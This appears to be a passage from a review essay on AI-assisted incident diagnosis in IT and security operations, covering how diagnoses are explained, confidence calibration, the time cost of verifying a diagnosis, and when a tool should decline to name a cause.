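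Seeing the figures alongside the language model's explanation also makes it easier for engineers to notice when a claim is not supported by the data. In this incident, the model wrote that the client version was "responsible for 26.5% of errors". The count shows only that the version appeared in those errors. The other 73.5% did not involve that version, so withdrawing it could not have fixed them.

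The researchers ran Log-Insight ten times on each of 11 past incidents, and each run produced a ranked list of causes. A run scored 1 if the right cause came first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on, or 0 if it was missing. The average score was 0.79, and the right cause was in the top three in over 90% of runs. A language-model judge did the scoring, and a person who rescored a fifth of the runs agreed with it more than 90% of the time.

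On three of the incidents, Log-Insight averaged 0.84, compared with 0.56 for a version that gave the model log patterns without the statistics. This suggests that the statistics improved the diagnoses. The evidence that they helped engineers is much weaker. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues report that the operations team consistently named the statistics as the main reason for adopting the tool, but they don't say how many engineers there were or provide any measure of the engineers' decisions.

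### Alternatives and gaps

Exact figures can also support a wrong diagnosis if another cause would have produced them. *JustDiag!* is meant to guard against this by keeping a record of alternatives and contradictions. Its agents break each possible cause into claims and mark every claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. The record also lists the next checks to run.

In one incident, a server had a sudden surge of connections, a very high load and slow storage. A version of JustDiag without this record marked the case as solved and blamed an overloaded disk. The full version marked it as unresolved. It favoured the explanation that too many connections had overwhelmed the application, but kept the disk and a memory fault as alternatives. The engineers' account also blamed the connections. An engineer given the first diagnosis might have spent the outage working on storage, while one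 given the second would have known that storage still had to be ruled out.

An unresolved diagnosis is most useful if it specifies the measurement that would settle it. In this incident, an engineer could check whether the connections rose before or after the disk slowed down. With only "more evidence needed", the engineer would have to work out what to check.

However, a record without stated doubts can still be wrong. In another case, JustDiag marked the incident as resolved with no conflicting evidence and listed heavy disk writes as the cause. The engineers had attributed the incident to a burst of incoming traffic and considered the later strain on the server a consequence of that traffic.

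The evaluation of JustDiag covered 66 real incidents but involved no on-call engineers. A language-model judge compared each diagnosis with the engineers' account, and the average score was 57.7 with the record and 51.0 without it. The score for the quality of the investigation rose from 44.0 to 50.5, but part of that score is for listing alternatives and uncertainties, which JustDiag is built to do. Diagnosis took an average of 457 seconds with the record and 316 without it, and more than two extra minutes is a long wait during an outage unless the engineer can see partial results.

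The full record is also too long to read in an emergency. It contained 61 items on average, and the unresolved case had 139. An engineer needs only the favoured cause, the closest alternative and the check that would distinguish them, with the rest available for the review afterwards.

Explanations also need to show what information the tool lacked. In a real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that a program would not start because its software image, the packaged copy of the program, could not be downloaded. An automatic clean-up rule had deleted the image. ARGUS had no access to the cloud account that contained this rule, and the engineer could not tell from the message that any information was missing.

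ARGUS lists its failed queries in a collapsed block. But it had no way to query the cloud account, so there was no failed query to list. A tool therefore has to list the relevant systems it can't reach as well as the queries that failed. This list should be visible without a click if a missing system could change the diagnosis.

Statements of uncertainty can get lost when people pass an explanation on. At the university, analysts deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty from 26 of the 108 reports. They could often resolve it themselves, as they did with the students' tunnels. But if they don't record how they resolved it, the next reader can't tell whether anyone checked.

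### How long can a check take?

These details of presentation matter because a tool's diagnosis saves time on average only if engineers can read and check it quickly enough. Suppose diagnosing an incident by hand takes *m* minutes, the tool's diagnosis is right with probability *p*, and reading and checking it takes *c* minutes. The engineer can skip the manual work if the diagnosis is right but has to do all of it otherwise. The average time is *c* + (1 − *p*) × *m*, which is less than *m* only if *c* < *p* × *m*.

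Suppose manual diagnosis takes 40 minutes and a tool is right 25% of the time. A perfectly reliable check of its prediction then saves time on average only if it takes less than 0.25 × 40 = 10 minutes.

Real checks miss some mistakes. Suppose that 20% of the wrong diagnoses pass the check and that each one adds 30 minutes to the incident, perhaps because the engineer reverses a harmless release. The average incident then takes 0.75 × 0.2 × 30 = 4.5 minutes longer, so the limit falls to 5.5 minutes.

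That is the limit for an engineer whose alternative is to ignore the tool. An engineer could also accept the diagnosis without checking, and a check is worthwhile only if it beats both options. On the same assumptions, these are the limits for a weak tool and a strong one:

| A check saves time if it takes less than | Tool right 25% of the time | Tool right 87% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with ignoring the tool | 5.5 min | 34.0 min |
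| Compared with accepting without checking | 18.0 min | 3.1 min |

An engineer who needs more than 5.5 minutes to check the weak tool's diagnosis would do better to ignore the tool. With the strong tool, an engineer who needs more than 3.1 minutes would save time on average by accepting every diagnosis without checking. If the strong tool's message takes two minutes to read, that leaves only about one minute to look at the evidence. When a wrong repair could destroy data, a mistake does far more harm than a 30-minute delay, so a much longer check is worthwhile.

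A wrong diagnosis can also be useful if its explanation rules out some possible causes. Suppose this shortens the manual search by five minutes whenever the engineer catches the mistake. With the weak tool, that saves another 0.75 × 0.8 × 5 = 3 minutes on average, and the first limit rises from 5.5 to 8.5 minutes. This is a reason to list the causes the tool rejected, with the evidence against them.

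The calculation treats the quality of a check as fixed, but people can decide how long to look. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of missing a mistake after *V* minutes is *e*^(−*V*/*κ*). Here *κ* is the average time needed to find a mistake if there is one. If a missed mistake wastes *C* minutes and a caught one takes *R* minutes to correct, a worker loses the least time overall by stopping when the share of undetected mistakes has fallen to *κ*/(*C* − *R*).

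This expression doesn't contain the tool's error rate, which has a surprising consequence. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a missed mistake costs 60 minutes and a caught one 10:

| Tool wrong | Average time to find a mistake | Best time to spend checking | Wrong diagnoses accepted, of all diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 min | 4.6 min | 10% |
| 15% | 5 min | 2.0 min | 10% |
| 25% | 1 min | 2.5 min | 2% |

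When the tool's error rate falls from 25% to 15%, the engineer spends less time checking but accepts just as many wrong diagnoses. Making mistakes easier to find saves almost as much time, and the engineer accepts far fewer wrong diagnoses. Improving the tool's accuracy starts to reduce that number only once the tool is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile.

The model assumes that engineers know how often the tool is wrong. Lijo tested the effect of too much trust by having language models review short reports containing nine figures each. Some reviewers were told that mistakes were ten times rarer than they were. These reviewers checked seven fewer figures per report than reviewers who knew the true rate, and they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of reports, while the others let none through. This supports the reasoning behind the model, but people may respond differently.

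In a long investigation, it may help engineers to check an agent's work along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared people who confirmed an agent's work at intermediate steps with people who confirmed it only at the end, on tasks including online shopping and image editing. Intermediate checks cut the total time by 13.5%, and each check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to review. The saving was about 29% when the agent's mistake came early, but when it came late, intermediate checks made the task take slightly longer overall. An on-call agent could similarly show the suspected service before spending several minutes examining it. It shouldn't wait for a reply, though, since the engineer may be busy.

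### Writing the message

The expired certificate at the online shop shows how these findings might translate into a message. The details here are invented:

> Checkout is down because the payment service's security certificate expired at 02:00, and other services now refuse to connect to it. You can confirm this by reading the expiry date on the certificate (link). Refused connections rose from 0 to 212 per minute at 02:00 (link to query). The 01:40 release is another possible cause, but the service's memory use has not changed since then (link to chart). This tool cannot check whether a replacement certificate exists because it has no access to the certificate provider.

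The engineer can learn what is broken and why from the first two sentences, which take less than ten seconds to read. The quickest decisive check comes next, because an engineer who can confirm the date can start the repair without reading the rest. The explanation includes a line about the release because it happened 20 minutes before the outage and most engineers would suspect it.

A short message can leave out something important. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues, involving 18 analysts and 50 security incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a language model often omitted critical details or contained errors. Repetition and background are the safest things to cut, but conflicts and gaps in the evidence should stay, even if they make the message a few lines longer.

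Plain wording saves time because operators often struggle to understand the records. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a ten-month study of 3,090 questions that 45 security analysts put to GPT-4. The largest group, 31%, concerned understanding, analysing or writing commands. A message can prevent such questions by explaining a code where it first appears, as in "database timeout (return code 990000)". It should also include the code, because the engineer needs the exact text to search the logs.

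A tool should say that a factor is "responsible for 26.5% of failures" only if the tool has evidence that separates the cause from its symptoms. Otherwise, it should say that the factor "appears in 26.5% of failures," which describes only how often the factor was present.

Each link should open the exact query, with the service and time range already filled in. A link to a general dashboard leaves the engineer to find the right chart, and many of the analysts with five minutes per alarm failed at that step. A screenshot next to the link preserves the data the tool used, in case it has changed by the time the engineer looks. The live query also lets the engineer run checks the tool did not, such as the same count for the day before.

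## When does a confidence score help more than an explanation?

A confidence score, the estimated probability that a prediction is right, is a middle option between showing the prediction alone and explaining it in writing. An engineer can read "payment service, 85%" in a second. A tool can also withhold its prediction when the score is too low. Both uses depend on the score being accurate.

### Calibration error

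A confidence score is calibrated if predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and the same holds at every other level. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. It sorts *n* predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |*a*ₘ − *c*ₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m*, *a*ₘ is the share of them that are right, and *c*ₘ is their average confidence. Suppose a tool makes 100 diagnoses at two levels of confidence:

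| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0 |

The error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. All of it comes from the 90% group, whose predictions an engineer is most likely to act on.

A low calibration error doesn't make a score useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant guess can be perfectly calibrated. This tool is right half the time, so marking every diagnosis "50%" would reduce the error to zero. But an engineer could no longer use the scores to tell better diagnoses from worse ones. The original scores have an AUC of 0.60 for ranking right diagnoses above wrong ones, compared with 0.5 for the constant guess. Relabelling the 90% group as 60% would remove the error and keep the ranking.

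### PACE-LM

*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate confidence in a proposed root cause without access to the model that proposed it. The method first searches 98,308 past incidents for those most similar to the new one, then gives GPT-4 about 15 of them with their recorded causes.

GPT-4 then writes several analyses of whether these past cases provide enough evidence to reason about the new incident. After each analysis, it answers yes or no several times. The evidence score is the share of yes answers. Next, GPT-4 analyses the proposed cause and grades it for truth, support from the past cases and useful detail. The cause score is the average grade.

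Finally, software combines the two scores into one confidence figure. It chooses the boundaries between confidence levels that give the lowest calibration error on 2,000 other incidents. The researchers tested the result on 3,000 more. These are the calibration errors for causes that GPT-4 had proposed:

| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Cause score only, evenly spaced levels | 0.261 |
| Cause score only, fitted levels | 0.157 |
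| Both scores, evenly spaced levels | 0.118 |
| Both scores, fitted levels | 0.082 |

GPT-4's proposed causes were right 43.4% of the time, so giving every incident a confidence score of 43% would have produced an error close to zero. Better evidence that the scores were useful is that people judged 86% of the causes with 80 to 100% confidence to be clearly similar to the recorded cause.

The calibration errors also depend on GPT-4's grading of the causes, although the researchers used human labels to set the passing score for a cause. GPT-4 therefore proposed the causes, estimated the confidence and graded the answers, so any weakness it had would affect all three steps.

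### Can agents estimate their own confidence?

PACE-LM used a 2023 model that only read text. Today's agents run their own queries, but their estimates of success can still be poor. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at 22% of tasks. Estimates made before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Asking an agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

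*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that evidence-gathering tools such as web search, which return noisy results, systematically make agents overconfident. Log searches can also return noisy results, so they might make an on-call agent overconfident too.

Training can make an agent's confidence scores more reliable. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent when the confidence it stated at each step matched the final outcome of the task. In a simulated household, this cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent less successful. The outcome is known at once in a simulation, but engineers may take days to establish the cause of an incident. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) also notes that each labelled run is expensive because it needs model time, tool use and human evaluation.

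The Kubernetes tool *ARGUS* no longer asks the model to rate its confidence because the ratings varied between runs of the same incident. It now assigns a label based on the share of queries that succeeded and the number of background sources that matched. The label is "Very High" if every query succeeds and at least two kinds of source match.

This label measures how smoothly the investigation went, and a smooth investigation can still reach a wrong conclusion. Graders considered two of ARGUS's ten test diagnoses only partly correct, yet both would get "Very High" under the published rule. The three diagnoses with failed queries would get only "High", although all three were fully correct.

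Two of the six on-call engineers found the confidence label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it could do harm. One warned that showing high confidence too early could send the team in the wrong direction. Several suggested letting gaps in the evidence lower the label, but never raising it above what the evidence supports.

### What to look at first and where to look

A confidence score is most useful when an engineer has many predictions and little time. Suppose 25 of 100 alerts are real, and the engineer can investigate only 40. In random order, those 40 would include about ten real problems. If sorting by score puts 20 of the real problems in the first 40, the engineer finds twice as many. Explanations could help with sorting too, but the engineer would have to read all 100 first.

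In a single outage, "payment service, 85%" gives the engineer a reason to start with the payment service, but no indication of what to check there. If an explanation mentions the expired certificate, the engineer can check its expiry date, and after that the score no longer matters much.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared confidence scores with explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 students ten verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. An AI system suggested an answer to each question and got six right.

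| Shown with the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The model's explanations helped students follow its right answers and correct its wrong ones. This differs from the X-ray experiments, perhaps because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. The probabilities were also of little help, since they were often very high for wrong answers.

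On visual puzzles, with 100 other students, no aid helped significantly more than the AI's answer alone. Students who saw probabilities were right 60.5% of the time. The researchers then calculated from the existing answers that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and kept the student's answer otherwise. They did not test this in a new trial, but the result suggests that software can sometimes make better use of a score than the people who see it.

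Other experiments also suggest that people make limited use of scores. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that confidence only weakly predicted when they changed their answers. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes by 12%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's real performance but were not enough to improve joint decisions.

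A score can also change people's confidence in their own decisions. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that this confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and that the effect could persist after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were right reduced this effect, but engineers on call often don't get such feedback.

### When mistakes have unequal costs

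A score doesn't determine what to do until someone chooses a threshold for acting, and the right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being a real attack. Closing it costs *p* × *M* on average, where *M* is the cost of a missed attack. Escalating it for further investigation costs (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *F* is the cost of a false alarm. Escalating is cheaper if

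*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert whose probability of being an attack is above 1/11, or about 9%. That includes an alert that is 90% likely to be harmless.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested this threshold on a public set of network records. They used no real analysts. Fixed rules stood in for people, and a study with 40 participants is only planned. These are the results for one of two detectors, with a cost of 10 for each missed attack and 1 for each false alarm:

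| Simulated display | Escalate at | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Uncalibrated score | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Calibrated score with advice | 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |

With the other detector, the lower threshold cut missed attacks from 27,400 to 77. But Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that analysts who saw an uncalibrated score would wait for a score of 70%, and that those who saw the calibrated score would follow the advice, so the results show the value of a lower threshold but not how people respond to a display. The third rule also escalated "highly uncertain" alerts, but this couldn't have changed the results because these alerts had scores from 45 to 55%, already above the 9% threshold. The comparison also omits a policy of escalating everything, which would miss no attacks.

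The same reasoning applies to diagnoses. If accepting a right diagnosis saves 40 minutes and accepting a wrong one adds 30, an engineer who can't check should accept it when its probability of being right is above 30/70, or 43%. If the wrong repair would add ten hours, the threshold rises to 94%. Calibration matters a great deal at such thresholds, because a diagnosis marked 95% may really have a 60% chance of being right.

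An agent that gives no score can still treat the two mistakes differently by requiring more evidence for the riskier decision. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 security alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. With each of five common ways of organising its reasoning, the model missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. With one of them, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when they found some.

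The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The system can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless or has done a sufficiently complete search. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the other approaches, but the published rates imply that only about 12 of those alerts were false alarms.

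Caution may have larger downsides elsewhere than it did here. In this sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and caused no false alarms.

### Leaving a case open

A tool can also decline to name a cause, which researchers call abstention. Ghosh and colleagues argue that when a tool abstains, the engineer just keeps investigating, while a plausible wrong answer can divert their attention and delay the repair.

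*A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) defines two measures of the trade-off, coverage (the share of cases the system answers) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). If the tool with 100 diagnoses showed only those marked 90%, its coverage would fall from 100% to 50%, but its risk would fall only from 50% to 40%. Withholding low-scoring answers works well only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

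Finding causes and knowing when to stop appear to be different skills. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested both on 64 investigations of transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects. The official report had not determined the cause in 41 of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the reference cause in 84% of cases, but 91% of its answers presented as established something that the evidence only suggested.

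A small plane failed to climb and hit trees. A test after the accident found a weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were missing. The report listed the cause of the engine's power loss as unknown. Before it was trained on worked investigations, a model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, gave the cylinder as the cause and treated the case as settled. After the training, it left the cause open and listed what was missing.

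| Model | Closed when the cause was known | Left open when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained small model | 81.2% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 58.5% |
| Small model trained on examples | 44.9% | 93.5% |
| Same model, then rewarded for right decisions | 81.2% | 85.4% |

Training on examples alone made the model too cautious. The final version averaged 83.3% across the two columns, but a rule based only on the kind of agency that investigated would have averaged 83.0%, because some agencies rarely determine a cause. Within each kind of agency, where that rule does no better than chance, the model still averaged 74.1%, so it had also learned something from the evidence.

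The data set also includes server incidents, but these had no official findings, so the researchers used a language model to decide which ones to close. When they ran the model again, it closed only 5 of the 39 test incidents it had closed before. They therefore left server incidents out of the main results, and it remains uncertain how well this training works for on-call diagnosis.

Abstention is more useful if the tool distinguishes a case that needs another check from one where it has run out of useful checks. *JustDiag!* labels the first "need more evidence" and the second "stalled". The system seldom abstained, though, and marked 61 of its 66 real incidents as resolved.

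### Rare incidents

Confidence scores are least reliable when an incident is unlike earlier ones. When past incidents gave PACE-LM little evidence, it tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate right ones. In one case where it was confident and correct, machines "sometimes" failed after a restart or a bad update. The proposed cause repeated the recorded one almost word for word, which suggests that the system had found an earlier report of the same problem.

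A score is also hard to verify when there are few past cases. Suppose a tool has diagnosed five incidents of a rare type and got all five right. A tool that was right only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in 20 times, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05, so five successes are weak support for a claim of 90% confidence.

Pooling rare incidents with common ones provides more data but can hide poor results on the rare ones. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible causes that should include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, explains that this guarantee holds only on average and may weaken when new data differ from the calibration data. If the set includes the right cause in 95% of 900 familiar incidents but only 45% of 100 rare ones, the overall figure is still 90%. No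 set can include a cause that is missing from the system's list.

For an unfamiliar incident, a tool should report that it found few comparable cases instead of giving a middling score, because "40%" could mean that similar incidents had this cause 40% of the time or that the tool had almost no similar incidents to compare. An explanation with evidence from the current incident depends much less on past cases. Even if no certificate at the online shop had expired before, the engineer could read the expiry date.
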